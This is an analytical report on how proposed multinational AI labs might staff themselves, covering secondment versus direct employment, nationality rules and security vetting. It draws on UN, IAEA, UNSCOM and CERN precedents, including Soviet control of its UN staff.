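# Staff nationality, secondment and security vetting in multinational AI labs

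## What a multinational AI lab is and what its staff could leak

A multinational AI lab develops advanced AI and is jointly owned or overseen by several governments. As of October 2026, no group of states has built one. Private companies train the most capable models, and proposals for a multinational lab would move some or all of that work into a body controlled by more than one state. Advocates want to share the very high cost, keep any single country from controlling the technology, or slow a race between rivals. Under any of these proposals, researchers from several countries would work on things that other people would like to steal.

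A member state is a government that helps found, fund or oversee the lab. The host state is the one where the lab is located. A staff member's home state is their country of nationality or, if a government has lent them to the lab, that government. An insider is someone who uses authorised access to take secrets or do harm.

### From the atomic plans of 1946 to a "CERN for AI"

The first design for an international body doing secret research with international staff concerned atomic bombs. In March 1946 the US government released the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants who wrote it. The consultants, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and do its own research, including research on explosives.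 They reasoned that inspectors who lagged behind the science would not recognise violations. In June Bernard Baruch presented an amended plan to the United Nations. Under the Baruch plan only the Authority could study atomic explosives, and it would recruit its staff for proven competence and, so far as possible, on an international basis. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and the Authority was never created, so nobody learned how well an international staff would have kept its secrets.

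Among recent proposals, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the closest to that model. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The paper proposes a single facility on neutral ground, such as Singapore, which would be the only one in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues for a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, and dismisses a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable.

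The appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built a shared network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the note as closer to work in progress. Under the treaty, the founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes.

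European authors propose different partners. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution, named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made up of EU countries and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that cannot match the United States or China alone.

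These authors worry about different threats. Belfield worries about adversaries of the United States, and Petropoulos and colleagues about geopolitical competitors and malicious groups. Forethought worries about outsiders too, but also about the United States, the largest member. It wants every founding government to have a kill switch for the data centres, in case the United States takes them over once AGI exists. A lab guarding against an outside power looks for spies among its staff, but a lab guarding against one of its own members has to consider what loyal citizens of that member would do if their government called on them.

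### Weights, code, documents and know-how

One target for a thief is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To train a model, engineers feed it an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next word in each passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats for weeks or months on thousands of chips. A hypothetical training run might produce a model with one trillion weights.

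If each of the finished model's trillion weights takes up one byte, the model is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. No one could leak the weights from memory, because reciting them at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Someone who copies the file can run the model or train it further, given enough chips, but does not learn from the weights how to build its successor.

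The code for the same run includes the program that splits the model across thousands of chips, gives each chip its share of the text, and regularly saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint). The code is small enough to copy in seconds. An engineer who worked on it would remember how the difficult parts worked and could write them again elsewhere, though not line by line. The stolen files alone are much more useful to a thief whose machines closely resemble the lab's.

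Staff could also leak documents, including the plan for a training run, the results of the small experiments before it, the list of data sources and their proportions, and the logbook. Meta published such a logbook in 2022 with its model OPT-175B. Its engineers counted at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in about two months. When the training error rose sharply, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A file like that can be copied as quickly as code. Staff could also memorise its most valuable lines, which a bag search would not find. To take an invented example, advice to double the share of mathematics in the last tenth of the run could, if correct, save a rival months of failed experiments.

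That sentence is an example of training know-how, which includes the methods, settings, data recipes and experience a team needs to train a model, but not the weights. People can remember the settings and recipes. The experience is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and documents convey poorly. If the error jumps on the fortieth day of a run, the logbook from the previous run shows what the team did last time. An engineer who has sat through several such runs may be able to tell from the shape of the error curve whether the error will settle by itself, or whether the cause is a batch of bad data or one faulty chip corrupting the arithmetic for all the others. A wrong call can waste days on a very expensive machine. Newcomers learn to make this judgment by taking part in runs or working beside someone who has, so a state that wants this skill needs the person, probably for months.

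Protection against copying is easiest to design for weights, and the most inventive proposals address them. Forethought would encrypt the weights, give each founding member a part, and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could combine the parts. This method can't protect what engineers remember. For everything other than weights, the draft treaty gives the lab ownership of the intellectual property in its work, which allows a legal claim after a leak but does not prevent one.

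The European plans grew out of *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, which treats the security of files and people separately. It uses five security levels from the think tank RAND, running from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Most research would sit in an open tier at SL1 or SL2. In the upper tier, weights and algorithmic improvements would get SL3 protection at first, with central storage and rules on which employees can access the weights. Personnel security in that tier would start at SL4, with occasional tests of employees' integrity and an advanced programme against insider threats. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met SL3, the level at which a system can probably thwart insiders and criminal syndicates.

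A leaked idea can do more damage than a leaked model. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, MAGIC's researchers would look for ways to get the same ability out of smaller, less opaque models, as a safety measure. If the technique leaked, others could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that the lab should vet research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from the signatory countries.

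They are also confident that secrecy on this scale is possible, because the US military hid the nature of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, while some 130,000 people worked on it. The military did hide it from the public, but people were passing its secrets to the Soviet Union at the time. Belfield lists them in a footnote, and several were Americans.

### Four decisions

A lab's personnel system consists of four decisions: who employs the staff, who is eligible, who vets them, and what happens when they leave. No group of authors settles all four.

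The employer largely determines whose instructions staff follow. A lab can hire staff directly as international civil servants, who may take instructions only from the lab. They often have functional immunity, which protects them from national courts only for their official acts. A member state can instead lend staff on secondment, a temporary posting in which they keep their jobs with the state and are expected to return. Or the lab can have a company employ the staff.

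Forethought's draft treaty would have one or more companies develop AGI under contract, and presumably they would hire as they do now. The draft covers membership, equity, voting and profits but has no article on staff, probably just because it is a sketch. It requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions, such as which company gets the contract and when to release a model's weights. Personnel rules are not on that list, so a simple majority would settle them, and the United States would hold one by itself. Once the contractor was chosen, the other founders might have no real say over who works on the model.

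Forethought treats foreign researchers as leverage in getting the project started. It gives access to their talent as one reason for the United States to accept partners, and it thinks one threat allies could make is to ban them from working for US-based AI projects. Without an article on staff in the agreement, allies could still make that threat after everyone had signed.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a joint undertaking, a public-private body under EU law that can set its own pay and conditions. Its own employees would do the sensitive work, often in secure premises, while universities and companies across Europe would run most of the open programmes with their own staff. Private firms could also contribute staff to a programme in return for part of the intellectual property, which is close to secondment with the firm's share agreed in advance. Juijn and colleagues budgeted for 3,000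 staff at an average of €500,000 a year, or about €4.5 billion over three years.

Hausenloy and colleagues would select staff based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, where possible, international representation. They admit that including more countries may weaken security, so they would let every state join the worldwide ban on private AGI projects but admit only a few people to the most advanced research. They argue that excluded states would still sign for the economic benefits and greater safety. They may be right, although those states would be giving up their own programmes in favour of a lab they could not see into.

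Belfield's plan has the same problem, but more severely. Belfield notes that many government facilities require employees to be citizens, sometimes by birth, and to have no close friends or family in a hostile state whom that state could threaten. But Britain and Canada are supposed to contribute AI talent to the partnership, and a strict citizenship rule would exclude those people. Belfield does not work out whether the rule or the allied staffing would take priority. Belfield also says that a US company may not turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it to, so a contractor could not adopt such a rule on its own.

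Under the European blueprint, full member countries would get votes and access to the secure tier, while partial members would see only less sensitive work. But Petropoulos and colleagues oppose the kind of nationality requirements that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, imposed on itself, because the best candidate may come from outside. This leaves open how the lab would treat an outstanding applicant for a secure team who is a citizen of a country excluded from that tier.

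Abecassis and colleagues estimate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and hope to "call home" many of them with good salaries and a mission. Some would presumably come straight from American companies, so the lab might well bring in know-how from abroad before any leaks out.

Vetting is the investigation of a person's background, contacts and conduct, both before and during their access to secrets. A clearance is an authority's formal decision, after vetting, that the person may see secrets up to a stated level. States that agree to mutual recognition accept each other's clearances without repeating the investigation.

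In Belfield's account, the computing clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would run personnel, physical and digital security. The vetting could cover finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and staff might need approval before travelling to a scientific conference abroad. Belfield expects these measures to hurt recruitment and retention and to slow research. Allied scientists would also be giving these personal details to an agency of a foreign government. Belfield says Americans who worry about allied staff still think of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project.

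Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's scientists would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and would work in compartments. A compartment is a body of secrets open only to named people who need it for their work, and a clearance alone does not give access. As precedent, they mention without a source that CERN scientists who handle classified information need SECRET-level clearance. They do not name the authority that would investigate, for example, a Chinese and an American applicant for the same post, although they would like both countries to champion the project.

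From the start, the European plan would make partners' access to programmes depend partly on security clearance. Petropoulos and colleagues would have the lab widen clearances and tighten vetting only if its models crossed a danger threshold fixed in advance. This spares early recruits an intrusive procedure and keeps hiring fast, but people who joined under light checks would know a great deal by the time the heavier ones began. Withdrawing their access then would not remove what they had learned.

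The proposals differ most on what happens when staff leave. Scientists who left MAGIC would remain under non-disclosure agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects. The non-compete clauses would be less harsh than they sound if the worldwide ban held, because there would be no lawful project of the same kind to join. If the ban failed, the clauses would have to restrain people with some of the most sought-after skills in the world.

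Petropoulos and colleagues list as a benefit of membership that scientists and engineers "bring techniques back to their home institutions", and they cite the original CERN as proof that this works. They also want to stop sensitive technology from reaching competitors, and would go as far as expelling a member state for unauthorised transfer. Both aims apply to an engineer who returns from the secure tier to a university in Toronto or Zurich, but the blueprint contains no rule for deciding which of the engineer's skills may be shared there.

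## Seconded national staff and independent international civil servants

International organisations have employed both secondees and their own staff for decades, sometimes side by side. Their records show fairly well what a government can gain from the people it lends.

### Two kinds of contract

The rules for independent staff go back to the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Article 100, UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, putting efficiency, competence and integrity first, with due regard to hiring from as wide a range of countries as possible. Each recruit takes an oath that repeats the ban on outside instructions.

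| | Independent international civil servant | Secondee |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The organisation, from among applicants | The home government nominates; the organisation accepts or refuses |
| Who pays? | The organisation | The organisation or the home government, depending on the agreement |
| Who gives instructions? | The organisation | The organisation, at least on paper |
| Who promotes? | The organisation | The organisation during the posting; the home employer over a career |
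| Who disciplines? | The organisation, up to dismissal | The organisation can end the posting; the home employer can punish after it |
| Who can recall the person? | Nobody outside the organisation | The home government can refuse to extend the posting |
| Who provides the next job? | The organisation, if it renews the contract; otherwise the person has to find one | The home employer |

At the UN, secondees take the same oath as independent international civil servants. According to *Secondment from government service*, a page of guidance for new UN staff, the UN appoints and pays the people it borrows from governments, and they must follow its regulations. A government employee who wins a UN post must come on secondment or prove that the government has accepted their resignation. Secondees are therefore international civil servants while their posting lasts. They differ from the independent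 group mostly in the last rows of the table, since they know who outside the UN will decide on their next promotion.

The right to return can be weaker than it sounds, even between two parts of the UN system. The United Nations Dispute Tribunal (2015) heard the case of an employee whom UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had lent to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). As the loan neared its end, UNICEF advised the employee to look for suitable vacancies and raised a permanent transfer to the WMO as the next option. According to the United Nations (2015) summary of the ruling, the tribunal held that UNICEF owed the employee at least a good-faith effort to find a post. The tribunal awarded the employee money but no job. An AI researcher who spent three years at a multinational lab might find that the team at home had switched to other methods or closed. A researcher facing that risk has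 good reason to start talking to other employers before the posting ends.

The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants, works under similar rules. Article VII of the IAEA Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, to put efficiency, technical competence and integrity first in hiring, and to accept no outside instructions. It also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn in their work. The UN Charter's staff articles contain no such ban, but an AI lab would want one. Under the IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations*, members of the secretariat are international civil servants, as they are at the UN. An early draft of the IAEA regulations let the Director General fill a post by direct appointment or secondment.

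The agency also uses "cost-free experts", specialists whom governments lend to it and pay for. In mid-2007 the IAEA had 912 regular posts at professional level and above, of which 98 were vacant, and it published a breakdown of the regular staff by member state. The breakdown excluded cost-free experts, so members could not use it to work out how many specialists a rich government had placed in the agency. A lab that publishes the nationalities of its staff would need to include borrowed specialists, or the figures would mislead the members that can least afford to lend anyone.

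ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is perhaps the closest scientific model. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States founded it by a 2006 treaty, which allows for both direct employees and staff seconded by the members. Both groups answer only to ITER while they work there. But the members also build most of the machine's parts in their own industries, and they joined largely to learn how. ITER can put a Russian secondee next to an American employee without much worry because it exists to give all its members the ability to build a fusion reactor. An AI lab could adopt ITER's staff contracts easily enough, but if it had a secure tier, it could not be as relaxed about what staff learn.

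### When is a secondment genuine?

A government that lends someone to the UN gains a say over how long the person stays, so UN judges have had to decide when someone is really on loan. In *Higgins* (1964), the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff disputes until 2009, defined a secondee as someone who works away from the original employer but has the right to return at the end and keeps the right to promotion and retirement benefits there. In *Levcik* (1974), the tribunal held that the Secretary-General must take the government's decision into account only if all the parties have agreed to a secondment. Without that agreement, he may not use a government's wishes to justify his actions toward a staff member.

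Vladimir Yakimetz's case raised the question of what happens when a secondee falls out with the government that sent him. Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 and later moved to a planning office. At the end of 1982 the UN extended his contract for a year, in a letter that described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. On 8 February 1983 his superior told him he intended to request a further extension for him. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet posts.

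In November the UN told him that it would not renew the contract. Yakimetz replied that the General Assembly had promised "every reasonable consideration" for a career post to anyone with five years of good service. According to the UN's legal yearbook (United Nations, 1987), the Secretary-General's executive assistant told the *New York Times* that an extension needed Soviet consent and that the Soviets had refused, and another senior official wrote to the newspaper that a person on loan goes back unless their government agrees otherwise.

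Yakimetz lost before the tribunal in June 1984. His last contract was a secondment, so the UN could not renew it without Soviet consent, and he had no right to expect a renewal. The tribunal accepted that the Secretary-General could have offered him a career post without that consent, but he only had to give Yakimetz reasonable consideration. The judges accepted the Secretary-General's word that he had done so, without asking when or how.

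The case then went to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The court considered only whether the tribunal had failed to deal with a question put to it or had misread the Charter, and did not retry the facts. In May 1987 it found unanimously that the tribunal had not failed to deal with the question, and by 11 votes to 3 that it had not misread the Charter. Schwebel, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, thought the tribunal's judgement unsound even on the point where he voted with the majority. Knox (1991), in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, called the court's opinion poorly reasoned, although he worked for the US State Department and the United States had made submissions in the case. Yakimetz was left without a job, because the law allowed the Secretary-General to keep him but the Secretary-General, who needed Soviet cooperation on many other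 matters, did not.

Three Chinese staff members had a better outcome in 1990. Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao had trained on a UN course at a language institute in Beijing and joined the UN in 1984 as verbatim reporters, who transcribe what delegates say. Their letters of appointment said they were "on secondment from the Government of China". In the spring of 1989 their department recommended them for posts that could lead to a career. That summer the UN instead asked China to extend their secondments by two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of December and promised to name successors. By then the three had protested against Beijing's treatment of the student demonstrators, and they said they had also repeatedly refused demands to hand over their salaries.

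In *Judgement No. 482*, the United Nations Administrative Tribunal found that the three staff members had not been seconded. Nobody had produced a document describing the jobs in China they had supposedly left or the terms on which they would return, and Zhou had been a student before he entered the institute. The tribunal held that secondment is a matter of fact, which neither the UN nor a government can create by invoking it. The Secretary-General had therefore been wrong to ask for China's permission, and wrong to deny the three a career because the Chinese mission wanted to rotate its people. The tribunal ordered him to give them career posts or pay each of them three years' salary. Knox records that they got the posts.

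By this standard, many other UN secondments of the time were probably defective too. According to Knox, the UN usually recorded staff on loan from governments with a line in the letter of appointment, and wrote fuller agreements only when it lent staff to other organisations. Member states kept the practice. In December 1990 the General Assembly affirmed that secondment did not conflict with the Charter and could benefit both sides, and asked for a review of procedures, according to the United Nations' *Secondment from government service* (1991).

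An AI lab should put all the terms of a secondment in writing, including the home post, the length of the loan and the right to return, and the lab, the government and the researcher should all sign. Careful drafting protects the researcher's job at home, but it also strengthens the home state's hold over the researcher. The Chinese reporters kept their careers because their paperwork was poor. Had China given them real jobs and a proper agreement, it could lawfully have refused to extend their contracts, although the UN would still have had to consider them for career posts on their merits.

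A lab could loosen that hold by promising that any secondee may apply for a permanent post and that the home state has no vote on the application. Governments might then lend fewer of their best people for fear of losing them. The Soviet Union sent few citizens to the UN before 1954, partly because it feared that the status of international civil servant would lead to defections.

### How the Soviet Union managed its people at the UN

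By the 1980s the Soviet Union had overcome that fear by keeping control of its staff after they arrived. *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, gives the most detailed description. The committee counted 773 Soviet citizens in the UN and its agencies in 1984, of whom 469 worked for the UN itself and 69 for the IAEA. It reported that about a quarter of those in the Secretariat were intelligence officers, and that all the Soviet staff there had to help the KGB, the Soviet security service, when it asked.

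The foreign ministry and other Soviet bodies nominated citizens for UN posts, and people did not apply on their own initiative. The KGB investigated the nominees, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved each one. The KGB also supplied its own candidates, with invented careers, and staffed the UN office in Moscow that handled the applications. For many posts the UN could choose only from a very short list of Soviet names, and when one Soviet left, another usually took the post.

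New Soviet recruits reported to the Soviet mission, the country's embassy to the UN, before reporting to the UN office. The mission gave them instructions, supervised their work and wrote the evaluations that counted in Moscow. Each employee wrote an annual report that included an estimate of how useful the UN post was to the Soviet Union. Employees also had to report every contact with a foreigner, so some avoided Western friends in the UN's coffee shops to escape the paperwork.

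Each Soviet employee also handed their whole UN salary to a clerk at the mission, who returned what a diplomat of the same rank would earn plus 10 per cent. The committee traced the practice to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador in Vienna complained that young graduates in international organisations were earning three times his salary and buying Western cars. By the 1980s the scheme brought in about $20 million a year, or some $25,000 per employee. Other member states' contributions funded 90 per cent of these salaries.

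The committee's passages on science are the most relevant to a laboratory. Soviet staff began collecting technical information through the IAEA in the late 1950s. Posts in its libraries and research offices gave them legitimate access to Western equipment, publications, software and databases. Later, some of them ran research programmes and used UN money to build databases on subjects that interested Moscow. They also copied technical literature on UN machines and shipped boxes of it home. The committee also described theft of hardware, but much of the activity was ordinary work that happened to suit the home state. A Soviet programme director who commissioned a study to fill a gap in Soviet knowledge might not have broken any rule about secrets.

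American intelligence agencies prepared the report for the committee, and they had an interest in its findings because the Soviet Union was their main adversary. The report gives no method for its figure of a quarter. Senator William Roth, a member of the committee, had a bill before Congress to restrict the travel of Soviet UN staff. He announced the findings a week before publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985), which put the number of alleged spies at 200. The restrictions became law soon afterwards, as the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* records with approval. The committee also contrasted Soviet practice with that of Western staff, who were normally independent, but did not dwell on the loyalty checks that the United States had run on Americans at the UN since the 1950s.

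Other sources give some support to the account of how the system worked. The New York Times' *Spying at the U.N.* (1985) quotes Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet at the UN until he defected in 1978, as writing that every Soviet who took the oath had to commit perjury. Qiu, Zhou and Yao made a similar complaint about salaries against a different government and asked for the money back. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal dismissed their claim on procedural grounds, without deciding whether it was true. On balance, central control and salary deductions seem well supported, but the share of intelligence officers much less so.

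Secondment made this control easier, since it let Moscow choose the people and decide on their next jobs. But the Soviet state could also have pressured a citizen with a permanent UN contract whose family lived in Moscow. The committee noted that ordinary Soviet ministries generally had weak and informal links with the people they occasionally lent. The mission, the party and the KGB exercised the tight control. If an AI lab employed everyone directly, a government would lose its power over staff members' promotions and extensions but keep its power over their relatives, passports and pensions.

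The UN also had rules that could have stopped most of this, but it did not enforce them. Western diplomats protested about individual cases, and the Secretary-General blocked some Soviet personnel moves, but he depended on Soviet support for his diplomacy. The director of a multinational AI lab who caught a secondee reporting to a large member would depend on that member in much the same way, especially if it supplied the electricity or a third of the budget.

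### The inspectors in Iraq

The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of seconded staff. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM needed people who could recognise a nerve-agent plant or a missile engine test stand. Most of these people worked for governments, which lent them to UNSCOM and generally kept paying them. UNSCOM also relied on governments for aerial photographs, communications equipment and tips about where to look.

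Iraq accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, and it was partly right. In early 1999, after the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 just before American and British air strikes, American newspapers cited US officials as saying that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover. The *Washington Post* reported that over three years the United States had placed agents and listening equipment in UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, maintained that he had accepted intelligence help only for disarmament. That may well be true, which would mean that a member state can use an organisation for spying without its head knowing.

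The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, drawn from the broadest possible range of countries. They had UN contracts and salaries. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, became chairman. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, when they left ahead of the American-led invasion. No comparable story about intelligence officers among them has come out.

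The difference can't be confidently credited to the contracts, because too much else changed. Blix accepted intelligence from governments on the understanding that they would get none in return, and he could have imposed that rule on secondees as well. UNMOVIC inspected for less than four months, against more than seven years for UNSCOM, so a government had far less time to set up an intelligence operation inside it. The exposure of such an operation in UNSCOM had also just embarrassed Washington. Iraq was facing an invasion and opened sites that it had kept closed in the 1990s. UNMOVIC also kept a roster of trained experts, many of whom stayed in their ordinary jobs until it called them. They signed UN contracts when they went to Iraq, but some still had a government post to go back to, which made their position similar to that of secondees.

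The UNSCOM affair involved equipment as well as staff. A member state that installs the radio relays, or the network switches in an AI lab, can listen without any of its nationals on the payroll. Changing the employment contracts would have done little about that. UN contracts can more plausibly remove an excuse. An inspector who reports to a national agency while on its payroll can claim to have been doing what both employers expected, whereas one on a UN salary who does the same has plainly broken an undertaking, and the UN can dismiss them for it.

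### Do secondees stay loyal to the government that sent them?

Spying cases over-represent disloyalty because uneventful secondments are rarely reported. The European Commission's "seconded national experts" are a more ordinary sample. Most are civil servants from member states. Their home employers keep paying their salaries and the Commission adds an allowance, but Commission rules forbid them to take instructions from home. If loyalty followed the employment contract, they should act as agents of their governments.

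Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol tested this in *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008), using surveys and interviews of current and former experts. Their respondents behaved mostly like members of the Commission while they worked there. They took their cues from their department, their professional expertise and, to a lesser degree, the Commission as a whole. The researchers attributed this mainly to how the Commission organised the work, and only partly to a deeper change in the experts' outlook. Little of the Commission's influence on the experts remained once they returned to their ministries.

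This is decent evidence against the idea that secondees covertly represent their governments. People who work all day with one team, under one manager, tend to adopt that team's concerns, whoever pays them. It also fits the Senate committee's remark that secondees have weak links to the ministries that lend them. Most governments do not have a mission and a security service monitoring each person they lend.

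The surveys are not conclusive for an AI lab. They rely on self-reports, and an expert who was secretly briefing a ministry would be unlikely to disclose it. The experts also came from friendly states and worked mainly on policy, where divided loyalty would bias the documents they drafted. In a laboratory, the concern is what a person knows. An engineer might be wholly loyal to the lab for three years, then return home, shift loyalties in the way the surveys describe, and still remember how to fix a failing training run.

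### The case for borrowing staff anyway

UNSCOM could begin inspecting within weeks of its creation because governments already employed the specialists and could order them to go. Advertising posts worldwide, interviewing candidates and weighing nationalities takes far longer. Such a delay would hurt a new AI lab more than most international bodies, since methods can go out of date before all its teams are in place.

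Secondment also helps when specialists are scarce. Perhaps a few hundred people had hands-on experience of the weapons that UNSCOM was looking for, and few of them wanted to leave their careers for a temporary body with an uncertain future. A loan let them join without giving anything up. The same would hold for an engineer with a good position at an AI company. But unlike the nerve agent specialists, who mostly worked for states, the people who have trained the largest AI models mostly work for companies, and a member state can't second someone it doesn't employ.

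Companies could lend staff to the lab, and the European plan of Petropoulos and colleagues comes close to this, but the *Higgins* test would be awkward to apply to such loans. Under that test, a secondee keeps the right to promotion and retirement benefits at home. For an employee of an AI company, the equivalent would be shares that gain value if the company pulls ahead. The lab would then have a staff member with a direct financial interest in what a competitor learned. It could ask such people to give up or freeze their shares during the posting, but it would lose some of these people as a result.

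Cost-free experts save the organisation money because the lending state pays for them. The saving is a weaker argument for secondment than it seems, because the arrangement favours states with money and specialists to spare and gives them more people inside the organisation than their formal share. At the average cost per employee that Juijn and colleagues budgeted, a hundred free experts would be worth €50 million a year. A director would find that hard to refuse, even from a member that already had more influence than the others liked.

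The strongest argument for secondment may be political. A government is more likely to give a lab money, chips and authority if some of its own people work there and can tell it, within the rules, that the lab is competently run. The government also gets those people back with more experience. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal ruled against the Secretary-General on every point that mattered to the three Chinese reporters, but it found nothing unlawful in a rotation system as such. It thought that a pool of trained linguists returning to China would serve both China and the UN, provided that the system was based on genuine secondments and still allowed for permanent careers.

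A lab could follow ITER in employing both secondees and direct staff, and assign work by type of contract. Secondees could work on safety testing, evaluation and applications, where a member gains confidence from having its own people present and the lab loses little when they leave. Direct employees on long contracts could manage the large training runs, so that the lab relies most heavily on people whose next promotion it controls. Members would object that the interesting work had gone to staff they could not recall, and the largest would probably ask for exceptions.

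## Nationality rules in hiring and access

Nationality rules determine who can get a contract at a multinational lab and what work they may do. An eligibility rule reserves jobs for nationals of the member states, which gives the countries that fund the organisation first claim on its salaries and gives other countries a reason to join. A distribution rule shares posts among the members, by region or financial contribution, so that no state dominates the staff. An exclusion rule keeps nationals of particular states out of particular work, usually for fear that they will pass on what they learn.

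Only exclusion rules have much to do with secrecy. Eligibility and distribution rules mostly settle arguments about money and influence. A distribution rule can make a lab less secure if it requires the director to fill a sensitive post from one country's short list.

The United Nations has the most elaborate distribution rule. Since 1988 it has calculated a target for each member from three factors. For the posts that the system covers, 40 per cent of the total goes equally to all members, 5 per cent follows population and 55 per cent follows contributions to the budget. In an organisation with N members and P such posts, a member with a share p of the population and a share c of the budget has a target of

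P × (0.40/N + 0.05p + 0.55c).

The UN accepts staff numbers within about 15 per cent of a country's target, and allows small countries a wider margin. Suppose an AI lab with ten members and 1,000 posts adopted the formula. A member with 20 per cent of the population that paid 40 per cent of the budget would get 270 posts, and a member with 2 per cent of each would get 52. If posts were allocated by budget share alone, the two would get 400 and 20. The largest payer would probably prefer that rule, while the small members would want something like the UN's.

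The formula counts staff but does not account for what they can access, so the published figures would look the same whether a member filled its 52 posts with accountants or with engineers working on the largest training run.

### Who may work at CERN

CERN combines an eligibility rule with a loose distribution rule. Under its *Recruitment Policy*, applicants from non-member states are ineligible except for a minority of posts in experimental and theoretical physics. The Director-General can make an exception if nobody from a member state has the necessary skills. Nationals of associate members, which have a lesser form of membership, may apply, but their country's share of the budget limits how many of them CERN appoints. Ireland became an associate member in October 2025, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Until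 about then, Irish engineers could not apply for most jobs there.

CERN has no fixed hiring quota for nationals of its full members. The September 2016 version of CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007) requires the Director-General to look first for competence and integrity, and then to "strive" for as fair a distribution of nationals as possible. Recruiters must also consider each member's "return coefficient", which compares what a country gets back from CERN with what it pays in.

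The eligibility and fair-distribution rules cover a minority of the people who work at CERN. They do not apply to users, the scientists who come to build and run experiments while remaining with a university or institute elsewhere. At the end of 2025, CERN had 12,639 users, 1,235 fellows and graduates, and staff equivalent to 2,575 full-time posts, according to its *Annual Progress Report 2025 Appendices* (2026).

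About a third of CERN's users at the end of 2024 came from institutes outside its member and associate states. CERN (2025) counted 2,101 from the United States, 472 from China and 11 from Ireland, which had not yet joined. An American physicist can work on CERN's detectors for a whole career without being eligible for most of its staff jobs.

Those figures are by institute, and figures by nationality can look quite different. CERN's *Users by Institute and Nationality* (2021) gives both for 2020. Of 1,388 users from Italian institutes, 1,287 were Italian, but only 528 of the 875 from British institutes were British, and 91 of the 329 from Swiss institutes were Swiss. If an AI lab admitted visitors through partner universities, as the European proposals would for open research, a Swiss partner might send mostly non-Swiss visitors. If the lab reserved staff posts for members' nationals but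 gave these visitors the same access as staff, it would keep its paid jobs for those nationals but do very little to restrict access by nationality.

### Does CERN have any secrets?

CERN can be relaxed about its visitors because its work is open. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) says it must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Under Article III, member states may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Under the staff rules, employees need written permission to talk publicly about how CERN runs, but not for communications directly about its science. A secret AI lab would want rules nearly opposite to these.

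CERN's 2016 rules required new arrivals to supply the results of a medical examination and proof of family status, nationality and qualifications. Visiting associates also had to prove that they had insurance and a legal link with their home institution, and the Director-General could ask for references. The rules on appointment do not mention clearances, which makes it hard to believe the footnote in which Hausenloy and colleagues mention CERN scientists with SECRET-level clearance.

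CERN changed that page of its *Staff Rules and Regulations* in July 2024, according to a notice of amendment, but a new staff regulation could not override the convention's duty to publish. Some CERN physicists may well hold a clearance from other work for their own governments, but the footnote is almost certainly wrong about how CERN protects its research. It also credits the IAEA with monitoring scientists at nuclear facilities for insider threats, when states do the monitoring and the IAEA publishes guidance on how to do it.

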